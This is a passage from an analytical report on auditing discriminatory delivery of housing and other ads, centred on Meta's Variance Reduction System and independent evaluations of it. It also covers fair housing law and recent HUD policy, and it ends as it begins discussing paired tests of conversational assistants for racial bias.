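| Estimated race, at most 10% | 77.2% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 61.0% |

Meta met every target that applied in these periods, including those for smaller ads, and Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's to the decimal place. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse had little ability to check the impression counts.

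Some ads would have met the thresholds without the system, so high coverage alone does not show how much the system achieved. In early 2023, 12.4 percent of ads with at least 300 impressions exceeded the 10 percent threshold for sex and 24.4 percent exceeded it for race. If the system was reducing those shares by as much as the better version had in the two-week test, a rough estimate is that about half of housing ads would have exceeded each threshold without it.

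Guidehouse did not receive data on individual users, so it created synthetic users and ads to test Meta's methods. Meta processed this data 30 times, with different random noise each time. One ad's variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent, although the underlying impressions were identical. On average, the noise raised the variance from 5.0 to 6.7 percent and cut coverage at the 5 percent threshold from 54.2 to 32.9 percent. When an ad's audience already closely matches the baseline, random changes to the counts mostly push the two apart.

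Noise therefore usually makes Meta's results look worse. It could improve coverage if more ads were just above a threshold than just below it, but Guidehouse found the opposite pattern in its fifth report, from October 2024. Errors in BISG, by contrast, tend to hide racial skew, as Imana and colleagues showed for ad audits, and there is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out.

Meta estimates each eligible ratio from a sample of users, normally 6,000, but in late 2023 it discovered that its software often returned fewer. According to Guidehouse's third report, from March 2024, about one sample in ten had less than three quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse treated 385 users as enough because a sample of that size estimates a percentage to within about 5 points, 95 percent of the time. That margin is loose for deciding whether an ad is within 5 percent of its baseline.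 With 6,000 users, it is about 1.3 points. Meta drew new samples daily, which would average out some of the error in longer campaigns. Guidehouse calculated how much the samples below its minimum could have inflated coverage and concluded that Meta would have met the targets anyway. Meta replaced the software in January 2024.

In its fourth report, from June 2024, Guidehouse found that Meta had left some ads out of the calculation because the advertisers had labelled them as both housing and another category, such as credit. The system had still adjusted the bids for these ads, and Meta met the targets when Guidehouse included them.

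The term of the settlement ended on 27 June 2026.

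## What independent tests found about the remedy

Guidehouse checked Meta's results using Meta's data. In 2025, Imana and colleagues published the first independent evaluation of the Variance Reduction System, based on ads they bought as ordinary advertisers. They found that the system reduced racial skew in ads declared as housing, but that those ads reached fewer people for the same money.

### Switching the system on

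To isolate the system's effect, the researchers had to run the same ad with and without it. Meta applies the system to any ad that the advertiser declares as housing. Advertisers must declare housing ads, and Meta may reject the current and future ads of anyone who doesn't, so the researchers used ads unrelated to housing and declared one copy of each as housing. As far as they know, Meta does not reject ads for this.

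The researchers used six ads. They expected Meta to show an ad for a hair product mostly to Black women and one for golf mostly to white men. Of the other four, two were for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product. Each audience was a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. As in earlier audits, they inferred viewers' race from their region.

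Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions, enough for a real housing ad to count towards Meta's targets. Six ads, two traits (race and gender) and three repeats made 36 pairs. Each copy got its own audience list, because two copies of one ad would have competed for the same users. Earlier auditors had given both ads in a pair the same audience.

The researchers also needed each group's eligible ratio, the baseline from which Meta measures variance. Meta does not disclose it to advertisers, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of all the ads declared as housing, assuming the system was pulling those ads towards the baseline. The average audience was 42 percent Black and 58 percent white, and 45 percent men and 55 percent women.

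This is somewhat circular, because if the system had pushed every ad towards the wrong mix, the researchers would have mistaken that mix for the baseline. But they also had Meta's estimates of audience size for each group, which they had uploaded separately. Their lists were evenly balanced, though Meta could not match every voter to an account and matched some groups more often than others. The estimates implied that 43 percent of the matched users were Black and 45 percent were men, very close to the averages.

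### Less skew in housing ads, little change in others

In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. It was below 5 percent with the system in 15 of those tests. In the tests of gender, 15 of the 18 ads had a variance below 5 percent even without the system, so there was less to correct.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, so the researchers also declared the hair product ad as each of those, using three audiences:

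| How the researchers declared the hair product ad | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| Not declared | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The employment and credit versions of the ad stayed much closer to the undeclared version than to the housing one, and their variance remained above 10 percent. The settlement's targets applied only to housing. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta holds its voluntary categories to a looser standard, and they urge it to publish whatever targets it uses. A test of one ad can't show how employment and credit ads are delivered in general, but it gives job seekers little reason to assume they have the same protection as people looking for apartments.

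### Fewer people for the same money

On average, the ads declared as housing reached 9.82 percent fewer people than their undeclared copies and cost 12.02 percent more per person reached. The higher cost largely follows from the lower reach, because the budget was fixed. For example, spending $20 to reach 902 people instead of 1,000 raises the cost per person from 2 cents to about 2.2 cents.

The system could raise an advertiser's costs either by raising a bid, which may make that user more expensive to reach, or by lowering one, which may lose a user the ad could have reached cheaply. The researchers could not tell how much each contributed, because Meta does not tell advertisers how the system changed their bids. A landlord whose ad reached fewer people could not know that the system was responsible.

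### Three gaps in the target

Meta could meet the settlement's targets by showing an ad repeatedly to the same people, by correcting only small ads, or by levelling down. Imana and colleagues observed levelling down, but they identified the other two possibilities from the settlement's wording and have no evidence that Meta did either.

Meta can meet the targets by showing an ad repeatedly to the same people because the targets count impressions, not reach (the number of different people who saw the ad). Suppose the baseline is half men and half women. If Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, both groups have 100 impressions and the variance is zero. A second showing may help someone who missed the ad the first time, but showing it 100 times to one woman does nothing for the 99 other women who could have seen it.

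Meta could also correct only small ads, because coverage counts every ad equally once it has enough impressions. Suppose there are nine housing ads with 1,000 impressions each and one with a million. If Meta corrects only the nine small ads, coverage is 90 percent, but the uncorrected ad accounts for 99 percent of the impressions.

To estimate how much this could matter in practice, the researchers used political ads, for which Meta publishes data on campaign size. They sampled nearly 33,000 that ran in the United States in 2024 and had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The settlement lets 19 percent of the larger housing ads exceed a racial variance of 10 percent. Leaving out 19 percent of the political ads at random would exempt 19 percent of impressions, but leaving out the largest 19 percent would exempt 78.9 percent. The settlement also lets 39 percent of ads exceed a variance of 5 percent,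 and leaving out the largest 39 percent would exempt 90.3 percent of impressions.

These figures are based on the assumption that housing campaigns vary in size about as much as political ones. There is also a little evidence that Meta was not neglecting larger ads. In Guidehouse's report on May to August 2024, 85.5 percent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within 10 percent for race, compared with 83.8 percent of all ads with at least 300. But an ad with 1,001 impressions is still tiny, so this comparison doesn't show how the biggest campaigns did. Guidehouse had each ad's impression count and could have calculated the share of all impressions that came from ads within the threshold, but the settlement did not require it.

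In the example of the landlord whose apartment ad reached 900 men and 500 women, Meta could level down by lowering his bids for men until the ad reached 500 of each. The variance would fall from 14.3 percent to zero, but no more women would see the ad and 400 fewer men would.

Imana and colleagues looked for this in the six pairs of hair product ads, three testing race and three testing gender. In four pairs, the copy declared as housing reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth, it lost a substantial number of viewers in one racial group without gaining a similar number in the other. The system was supposed to shift these ads away from Black users and women, so some loss among them was expected, but in most pairs the ads did not gain viewers among white users or men.

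### Why a platform might level down

In *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) used simulations to find when levelling down would be the most profitable way to comply with a fairness rule. For each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women in their model, a platform chooses between showing an ad for something valuable, such as a job or a home, and showing something else. It earns money from the valuable ad only if the user clicks.

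Suppose, using figures in the simulated range, that an advertiser pays 20 cents per click and that men and women are equally likely to click. The platform earns 3 cents if it shows a man something else, but 40 cents if it shows a woman something else, because other advertisers pay more to reach women. Without a fairness rule, the platform shows the ad to any man with more than a 15 percent chance of clicking, since 15 percent of 20 cents is 3 cents. It shows the ad to no women, because even a certain click would earn it only 20 cents.

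Now suppose a regulator requires the ad to reach equal shares of men and women. For every man who sees it, the platform must also show it to a woman. Even if both are certain to click, the platform gains 17 cents on the man and loses 20 cents on the woman. Its most profitable option is to show the ad to nobody, which also satisfies the rule. In the simulations, this happened once the alternative for a woman was worth about 35 cents.

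Baumann and colleagues then added a second rule, that the platform must show the ad as many times as it would have without the first. If 40 men would have seen the ad, the platform now has to show it to 20 men and 20 women. Women gain at men's expense, and the platform loses revenue. In practice, it could recover that money by charging advertisers more, unless regulators prevented it. In the model, each person can see the ad only once, so impressions and reach are the same. On a real platform, a rule that fixed only the number of impressions would let the platform show the ad to the same people repeatedly.

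The cost also depends on how the regulator defines fairness. When women were much less likely than men to click, giving both groups equal exposure cost the platform up to 4 percent of its revenue from the auctions in which the ad competed. The platform lost about 0.01 percent when the rule required only equal click rates among the men and women who saw the ad, but that rule hardly changed who saw it. Meta's settlement uses something close to the more expensive standard, equal exposure, so Meta has a reason to look for cheaper ways to comply.

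The simulations omit much, including auction details and price differences among users in the same group. They explain why levelling down could be profitable, but they can't show that this is why Meta's ads reached fewer people.

### Splitting the budget

To test whether the loss of reach was avoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad declared as housing. In 36 comparisons, the split campaigns nearly always reached more people in each group and cost less per person. The loss therefore seems to come from how Meta built its system rather than from the goal of balancing an audience.

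The method has limits, and the researchers do not present it as a finished remedy. Corpus and Koenecke found on Google Search that equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. Imana and colleagues report the reach and cost of their split campaigns but not whether those campaigns would have met the settlement's variance targets. The number of campaigns also grows quickly, from eight for two sexes and Meta's four racial groups to 40 if five age bands are added, which is a lot for a landlord with a $20 budget.

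Landlords mostly don't know the race of the people they advertise to, and Meta's rules don't let them choose a housing audience by race or sex. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using its existing estimates of users' race. This would openly sort users by race, which the current system was designed to avoid. Baumann and colleagues point out that if the current system succeeds, the result is the same as using those traits directly.

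### How far the results go

The evidence that the system reduces racial variance is fairly strong. The reductions were large and appeared in every pair, and the match rates support the estimated baseline. To save money, the researchers did not repeat the tests with the regions swapped, so some of the skew they attribute to race could be regional. But both copies of each ad used the same regions, so location cannot easily explain why one was less skewed than the other.

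The figures for reach and cost are less certain. The two copies had different audiences and may have faced different competition, so a single pair is weak evidence. Averaging over 36 pairs helps, but the researchers chose ads they expected to need a lot of correction, and none were for housing. An apartment ad might need less correction and lose less reach. The system also took a few hours to start working, which is a large part of a 24-hour campaign. A month-long campaign with a $5,000 budget could have better or worse results.

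The evidence of levelling down is the weakest, because it comes from six pairs of one ad. After publication, the researchers also found that they had miscalculated the reach and cost figures for men in those pairs. They corrected the figures and say their conclusions stand. Both groups lost viewers in four pairs, three of which tested gender, so that count depends partly on the corrected figures. The researchers have posted their data online in *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts*. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the evaluation.

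### What the paid reviewer could not check

Guidehouse could not have found most of this. For each ad, it received impressions by group, but not the number of people reached or what the advertiser paid, and it did not run ads of its own. If Meta had levelled down the landlord's ad, Guidehouse would have received a record of 500 men and 500 women and calculated a variance of zero. The record would not have shown that 900 men would otherwise have seen the ad.

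Guidehouse carefully checked the data it had. In its fifth report, it found that for 1.67 percent of ads, Meta's total impressions counted by sex and by race differed by more than 20 percent. Meta leaves out viewers it can't classify, such as those whose zip code it doesn't know. Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if all of these ads had missed the thresholds. For race, coverage at the 10 percent threshold fell from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, still above the target of 80.1 percent. But this check relied on Meta's counts for all the other ads.

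The random noise that Meta adds for privacy makes its counts harder to challenge, because if an outsider's test ads contradicted them, Meta could attribute the difference to the noise. Imana and colleagues write that Meta did not disclose, even to Guidehouse, how much noise it adds or how often it measures. But Guidehouse wrote that Meta's agreement with the Justice Department on the targets defines the noise settings. Outside researchers don't have those settings. Imana and colleagues suggest that future settlements require someone to certify that a company has added noise correctly.

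They also question why the figures need this protection at all. BISG is a public method, so anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same guess about her race. That is a fair point about the guess, but the counts could also reveal that a particular person had seen a particular ad.

### Writing a better target

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) turned the evaluation into a list of minimum standards for lawyers and enforcement agencies. She wrote it for Upturn, a nonprofit, with feedback from two of the researchers, so it isn't independent support for their findings. But it is a useful starting point for anyone drafting a settlement like Meta's.

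A target and its baseline should both count people. The 2022 settlement weighted users by how many ads they had recently seen, so Meta could show a housing ad less often to a group that had seen fewer ads and still match the baseline. A group may have seen fewer ads because its members spend less time on the app, but Meta also partly controls how many ads it shows them. Ebadolahi therefore argues that a target should not depend on past delivery.

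It should also take account of how many people each ad reaches. A regulator could require that ads within the threshold account for, say, 80 percent of people reached. That requirement alone would let Meta neglect small landlords, because a few huge campaigns could satisfy it. Imana and colleagues suggest a separate coverage target for each size of campaign, which would protect the audiences of both large and small campaigns.

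Preventing levelling down is harder, because a regulator has to decide whether any group may lose viewers. If none may, the landlord's ad has to reach at least 900 men and 900 women, and somebody has to pay for the 400 extra viewers. If only the total has to stay the same, as in the simulations, 700 of each is enough, but 200 fewer men see the ad. The second rule is cheaper and still helps women. Under either rule, the regulator should say who pays, or the platform can pass the cost on to landlords, as Meta seems to have done.

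Both rules require an estimate of how many people would have seen the ad without the system. Meta could provide one by leaving the system off for a small random sample of ads, as it did for the control group in its two-week test. The people eligible to see those ads would temporarily lose the system's protection, so the sample should be no larger than necessary.

An auditor should also be able to place ads without identifying them to the platform, just as housing testers do not tell a landlord who they are. The 2019 settlement let fair housing groups do this, but the reviewer under the 2022 settlement placed no ads. Money was not the obstacle, since the budgets for the 36 pairs came to $1,440.

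## What an audit must prove, and against whom

An audit can show that a company gave two groups different results, but that difference is not automatically illegal. A plaintiff has to prove either disparate treatment, which is intentional, or disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. Evidence that is nearly enough to prove one may do little to prove the other.

### Evidence of disparate treatment

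If a landlord tells a caller that he doesn't rent to families with children, that statement proves discrimination. Few defendants admit it so openly, so courts usually follow three steps from an employment case, *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). First, the plaintiff presents facts that suggest discrimination, such as an agent giving better service to someone of another race with the same budget and needs. The defendant must then offer a lawful reason. If he does, the plaintiff must persuade the court that it was not the real reason.

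In Newsday's Bethpage test, for example, Colpa's much shorter list of houses in the town would probably be enough for the first step. The agent could then point out that Lee had mentioned her husband's hospital job, and Colpa's lawyer could answer that Colpa had mentioned a mother in Bethpage. That answer would be more convincing if the same agent had given several more pairs of testers, none with any tie to Bethpage, lists that differed in a similar way.

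The plaintiff does not have to prove ill will. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery manufacturer had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional sex discrimination, even if the company only wanted to protect unborn children. By the same reasoning, an agent who sends Hispanic clients to Hicksville because she believes they would be happier there is treating them differently because of their ethnicity.

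### Evidence of disparate impact

The Supreme Court's leading case on disparate impact in housing is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). The Texas agency decided which proposed low-income developments would receive tax credits. It approved credits for 49.7 percent of the proposed units for non-elderly tenants in areas less than 10 percent white, but for only 37.4 percent in areas at least 90 percent white. A nonprofit argued that this kept Black families out of the suburbs. The Court allowed the claim by five votes to four, but warned that a plaintiff who relies on a statistical gap must identify a policy that caused it.

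HUD's regulation sets out the test in three steps:

1. The plaintiff proves that a particular practice causes, or predictably will cause, a disproportionate harm to a protected group.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial and legitimate interest.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

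The Texas nonprofit failed at the first step. In 2016, after the case went back to the trial judge, he ruled that the nonprofit had not identified a specific policy that caused the gap.

Suppose fair housing groups used this test to challenge Meta's practice of ranking ads partly by how likely each user is to respond. Paired-ad audits would help with the first step, because they rule out competition from other advertisers as the cause of a gap between two ads. Meta would then have to show that it needs the predictions, perhaps because they spare users irrelevant ads and save advertisers money. For the third step, the housing groups could cite the experiment by Imana and colleagues, in which splitting a budget equally among four groups of users reached more people than Meta's own remedy did. The housing groups would still have to show that splitting the budget serves advertisers about as well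 as Meta's ordinary delivery, because the experiment did not test that.

The main kinds of evidence from housing and advertising serve the two theories roughly as follows:

| Evidence | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated paired tests of one agent | Strong | Weak, unless the tests reveal a general rule that the agent follows |
| HUD's national studies | Weak against any particular agent | Weak, because no single policy lies behind the gap |
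| Test ads that exclude a protected group | Strong evidence of what the platform lets advertisers do | Limited, because they do not measure who missed real ads |
| Paired-ad audits | Suggestive | Strong on what caused the gap |
| Redfin's service by zip code | Weak | Strong, because a known rule has a measured effect |
| Meta's variance figures | Weak | Useful for the size of a gap but not its cause |

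Paired-ad audits can only suggest disparate treatment because they change the ad and keep the users the same. They can show that women made up more of one ad's audience than another's, but not that a particular woman would have seen an ad if she had been a man. In 2022 the Justice Department could allege that Meta fed users' sex and race into its algorithms, but an outsider who only buys ads cannot see the algorithms' inputs.

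### Who can sue

In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the company that ran an apartment complex near Richmond, Virginia, told Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, that it had no vacancies, but told Kent Willis, a white tester, that it did. Coleman could sue over the false information even though she had never intended to rent, but Willis could not, because the company had told him the truth.

The Court also let the fair housing group that employed the testers sue in its own name, provided it could prove that the company's practices had impaired its counselling and referral services. Many groups have since sued on this basis, often citing the money they spent on investigating.

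That argument is now much weaker. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), groups of doctors who opposed abortion claimed standing to challenge the rules for an abortion drug because they had spent money studying and opposing them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, saying that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The Court described *Havens* as an unusual case in which false information had directly interfered with the group's core services. A fair housing group that counsels home seekers may still meet that standard, but a research institute that has lost only the money it spent on its audit probably does not.

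Individual testers' right to sue is more secure, but some judges doubt it. *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) requires every plaintiff to show a concrete harm, even when a company has broken a statute. In 2023 the Supreme Court heard a case about a disabled woman who checked hotel websites for accessibility information without planning to stay at the hotels, but it dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether she could sue.

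Both parts of *Havens* create problems for anyone who tests a conversational assistant. Coleman had a right to truthful information about whether a home was available, but an assistant that leaves Bethpage out of its five suggestions has said nothing false about Bethpage. And if a researcher's program sends 10,000 requests under invented names, it is unclear who received the information. A person who types her own request and reads the answer is much closer to Coleman's position. A group planning to sue might therefore use the automated test to find the pattern, then have human testers or actual home seekers repeat some of the requests.

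### Websites and Section 230

A newspaper that prints a "no children" rental ad violates the Fair Housing Act, and so does the landlord who wrote it. A website that posts the same ad usually does not, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In 2008 a federal appeals court in Chicago relied on Section 230 to rule for the classified-ad site Craigslist, whose users had posted ads with phrases such as "no minorities". The people who wrote the ads were still liable.

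Section 230's protection ends when the service helps to create the illegal content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit considered a site that made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to filter search results. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the questions or the filter, because the company had designed them, but did protect the blank comment box, where users could write what they liked. In 2012, the same court ruled for Roommates.com on another ground, that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a roommate.

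Courts then applied this distinction to Facebook's advertising tools. Rosemarie Vargas, a single mother of Hispanic descent, said that she and a white friend had run the same housing search on Facebook side by side, in effect a paired test, and that the friend got more ads for homes in the places Vargas preferred. A lower court dismissed her case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), holding that she had standing and that Facebook's own targeting tools had helped develop the content. The decision was unpublished, so it does not bind other judges. Later that year, in *Liapes v. Facebook*, a California appeals court let a 48-year-old woman sue under state law over life insurance ads she said Facebook had kept from her because of her age and sex. Her claim covered Facebook's delivery algorithm as well as its targeting tools.

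Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects companies whose algorithms choose among other people's posts, so a plaintiff with the same evidence could win in one circuit and lose in another. In 2024 the Third Circuit treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that arranging and recommending posts is part of what a publisher does, so Section 230 applies.

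### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The most direct test of ad delivery so far concerns college ads. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that its algorithm disproportionately shows ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) connects these allegations to the paired-ad audit of college ads. Brody is not a neutral commentator, since he formerly led the legal team that developed the case.

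Education ads fall outside the Fair Housing Act, so the group used two local laws, the D.C. Human Rights Act and a consumer protection statute. It argued that Meta discriminated against its users and misled them by saying that it chose ads for their relevance without disclosing that race played a part.

On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss the case. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, the consumer statute lets a public interest organisation sue on behalf of a class of consumers, and Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District are such a class. The plaintiff therefore did not have to show the kind of injury that federal courts demand. It also did not have to show that Meta intended to mislead anyone, or that any user was misled.

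Meta argued that the Equal Rights Center had not adequately alleged an unjustified disparate impact. The judge replied that the group had identified a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, and connected it to a disparity. The Texas nonprofit failed at this step, but it had to prove its case, while the Equal Rights Center has so far only had to allege one.

She also rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. Meta pointed out that other companies had written the ads. She held that the alleged harm came from Meta's steering of the ads, not from what they said. It made no difference that Meta would have had nothing to steer without the advertisers' content.

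A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order does not establish that Meta discriminated. Meta had complained of "zero factual allegations about how many Black users in the District" had received such ads. Williams wrote that this did not affect the group's right to sue, but it could matter a great deal later. The college audit used voters in North Carolina and Florida, so it cannot show how many people in Washington missed an ad. The case was still pending when Brody wrote in November 2025.

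Meta would most likely defend its system by saying that it shows people the ads that interest them. Brody answers with *Henderson v. United States* (1950), in which a railway had reserved only a few dining-car seats for Black passengers and argued that few of them wanted to eat there. The Supreme Court said that average demand did not justify refusing a seat to an individual passenger. The comparison is persuasive if Meta's system uses race to predict interest. It is less persuasive if the system relies on what each user has clicked on, because the railway openly assigned seats by race.

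### Whether Section 230 covers an assistant's own words

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provided. It defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. When an assistant tells a user that Hicksville would suit her family, no third party wrote that sentence. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said that it does not cover text generated by AI. At the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that the law does not protect such text.

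A company could reply that its model only recombines what other people have written. The statute's definition of a protected service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes an assistant that summarizes rental listings. Courts have protected search engines that show extracts from other people's pages, and the company could argue that a summary differs from an extract only in degree.

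This reply works best when the assistant repeats what someone else wrote. If a landlord's listing says "no children" and the assistant quotes it, the company is in a similar position to Craigslist. The reply works badly for a recommendation. Even if every fact about Hicksville came from a third party's website, the assistant chose Hicksville and wrote the reasons for it. A court that followed the Fourth Circuit might protect the choice as a publisher's decision, but it would still have to explain who else had supplied the reasons. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over a false statement by ChatGPT, OpenAI won in 2025 without relying on Section 230.

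A company without immunity could still argue that it rents and sells nothing, so it cannot make a home "unavailable". Two federal judges split on a similar argument in July 2023. One, in Massachusetts, allowed tenants to sue SafeRent, which scored rental applicants for landlords. The other, in Connecticut, ruled for the screening company CoreLogic, reasoning that landlords made the decisions. A brokerage that puts an assistant on its own website would have more trouble with this defence than the model's developer, because the brokerage's business is finding people homes.

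### Federal policy since 2025

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can direct agencies but cannot amend the Fair Housing Act or overrule the Supreme Court. HUD has since said it will prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

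HUD also withdrew its April 2024 guidance on how the Act applies to advertising on digital platforms. The withdrawal took effect on 17 September 2025, but HUD did not publish notice of it until 6 April 2026. *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) explains that HUD now keeps guidance only if it is required by statute, matches the law, and reduces the burden of compliance. The guidance was never binding, and the notice confirms that people can still sue within two years of an alleged violation.

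In January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulation, including the three-step test. HUD said that the executive order told agencies to review such rules, that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and that the case law has changed since it wrote the regulation. It also objected that its rules presumed discrimination "when any variance in outcomes exists". That objection is hard to reconcile with a test that makes the plaintiff prove what caused the gap.

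HUD had not finalised the repeal by 10 August 2026, when it published a supplement and reopened comments for 60 days. It does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The supplement extends the proposal to Title VI, which bars discrimination by recipients of federal funds. In it, HUD argues that the threat of disparate impact liability pushes organisations to consider race to balance their results, which may itself be unlawful. The same objection could apply to Meta's Variance Reduction System, which deliberately balances audiences by estimated race.

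The National Fair Housing Alliance and other organisations replied that the regulation only writes down the standard that courts, including the Supreme Court, already use (NFHA, 2026). They called the repeal part of an illegal attempt to eliminate disparate impact under the Act. HUD maintains that the repeal would not change anyone's rights or obligations, and the law firm Spencer Fane notes that it would leave the statute and court-recognised claims in place.

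But without a regulation, courts may disagree about who has to prove what. A 2020 HUD rule would have required the plaintiff to prove that a policy was unnecessary to achieve a legitimate objective, according to Financial Services Perspectives. A court blocked the rule before it took effect. The rule would have seriously hindered outside auditors, who can measure a gap but seldom know why the company needs the policy behind it.

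### HUD's letter on steering

On 24 April 2026, Craig Trainor, HUD's assistant secretary for fair housing, sent the real estate industry a letter about steering (HUD, 2026). He criticized Realtor.com, Redfin and Trulia for keeping crime data off their sites, and the National Association of Realtors for telling agents not to answer questions about safety or schools. He said agents may discuss both subjects, and argued that buyers need the information, that a ban would raise "grave First Amendment concerns", and that steering requires an intent to direct people by race.

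For the last point, HUD relies on the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Village of Bellwood v. Dwivedi* (1990), under which a broker who sends customers of every race to the same neighbourhood is not steering. HUD also quotes Justice Samuel Alito's concurrence in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), where he wrote that acting "because of" a factor means that it plays some role in the person's thinking. The Supreme Court's main opinion in that case held that a whistleblower did not need to prove retaliatory intent.

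The Realtors' association had warned that agents' unconscious biases could affect how they describe a school, and the Alliance has told agents to avoid crime and school data. HUD calls this advice wrong and cites research that found only a weak link between implicit bias and behaviour. But Newsday's tests give the warning some support, because the agent who mentioned the school bus and the agent in the Brentwood test both said different things about neighbourhoods to their Black and white testers.

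Those agents would get little help from HUD's letter, which protects only those who share information "in an equal and consistent manner". An investigator cannot tell from one conversation whether an agent does that. The investigator has to compare what the agent told two similar clients, so HUD's position makes paired testing more important.

The letter gives more protection to an agent who directs everyone to low-crime areas, even if those areas are nearly all white. HUD would not treat this as steering. A private plaintiff could still argue that the practice has an unjustified disparate impact, and a court would not have to defer to HUD's letter any more than to its old regulation.

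### Money for testing

In its letter, HUD also tells groups not to spend federal grants on complaints about agents who share crime and school data equally. Most private testing groups depend on such grants, which come from a program Congress created in 1987. HUD used to award more than 100 of these grants, typically worth $75,000 to $425,000 each. In July 2026 it announced that none of the $56 million for fiscal year 2025 would go to private enforcement work. It planned to spend $46 million of that on five grants, including $25 million for a law school.

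HUD said that it was modernising the program and opening it to more participants. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued, and on 26 August Judge Myong Joun blocked the changes, as Raymond (2026) reported in *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*. Joun found that HUD had not given a reasoned explanation for them. The Alliance reports that by then the administration's attempts to cut funding had led most fair housing groups to reduce their services.

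States have more freedom to act. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they would continue to enforce them, according to NFHA (2026). Brody suggests that states also use consumer protection law against discriminatory algorithms, since that law does not depend on whether disparate impact survives. But a home seeker's protection would then depend on which state she lives in.

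### Proving intent when software chooses

If enforcers focus on intent, aggregate gaps are much less useful as evidence. Suppose an assistant recommends wealthier areas to its white users than to its Black users. The two groups may have asked for different things or had different budgets. Even a gap the company could not justify would not prove that race had influenced any answer. An auditor who sends the same request twice, changing only the stated race, rules out those explanations. She can also repeat the comparison hundreds of times, which no human agent would tolerate.

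The company could still argue that nobody intended the difference. Its engineers may never have written a rule about race, and the model may have learned the association from its training text. On this view the case is about disparate impact, because the engineers applied one neutral process to everyone. The company could cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), in which the Supreme Court distinguished a decision made because of its effect on a group from one made in spite of it.

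A plaintiff would answer that *Feeney* concerned a preference for veterans, which helped far more men than women but ignored sex when it ranked any individual. If an assistant changes its recommendations when a user says she is Black, her race changes her result, and under *Johnson Controls* the absence of ill will is no defence. This seems the better argument when the user states her race and asks for nothing that depends on it. It is weaker when the assistant reacts to her surname or zip code, since the company can say it was using those for some other purpose. In either case, the claim would be stronger if the company had seen the test results and kept selling the product unchanged.

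## Turning the paired test into a test of a conversational assistant

Suppose an auditor asks a conversational assistant, "I'm a Black woman looking for a one-bedroom apartment in Chicago for up to $1,800. Which neighbourhood should I try?" She then sends the same words with "white" in place of "Black". These requests are more closely matched than any pair of human testers, so Heckman's objection that testers may differ in ways researchers fail to notice has little force here. She can also send both requests at the same moment, so nobody can rent the apartment in between. The hard part is deciding what the one difference between the requests should be.

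### Choosing an identity cue

Samad and colleagues had their invented home seekers state their race, which makes the cue hard to miss. But people asking about apartments don't often mention their race, so an assistant is more likely to infer it from a name, a dialect, the place a user is moving from, or something the product stored from an earlier chat. An auditor might expect all these cues to give the same result, since they indicate the same group.

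Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that different ways of signalling a user's demographic group often do not lead to the same conclusion. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The prompts asked for advice about health, salaries and the law, and the right answer never depended on race or gender. In one, a user had been losing weight for two days and asked whether to see a doctor. The researchers signalled the user's race in four ways: a memory note with a first name, a note stating the user's race, an earlier conversation by a real person of that race placed before the request, or a version of the request rewritten in African American English.

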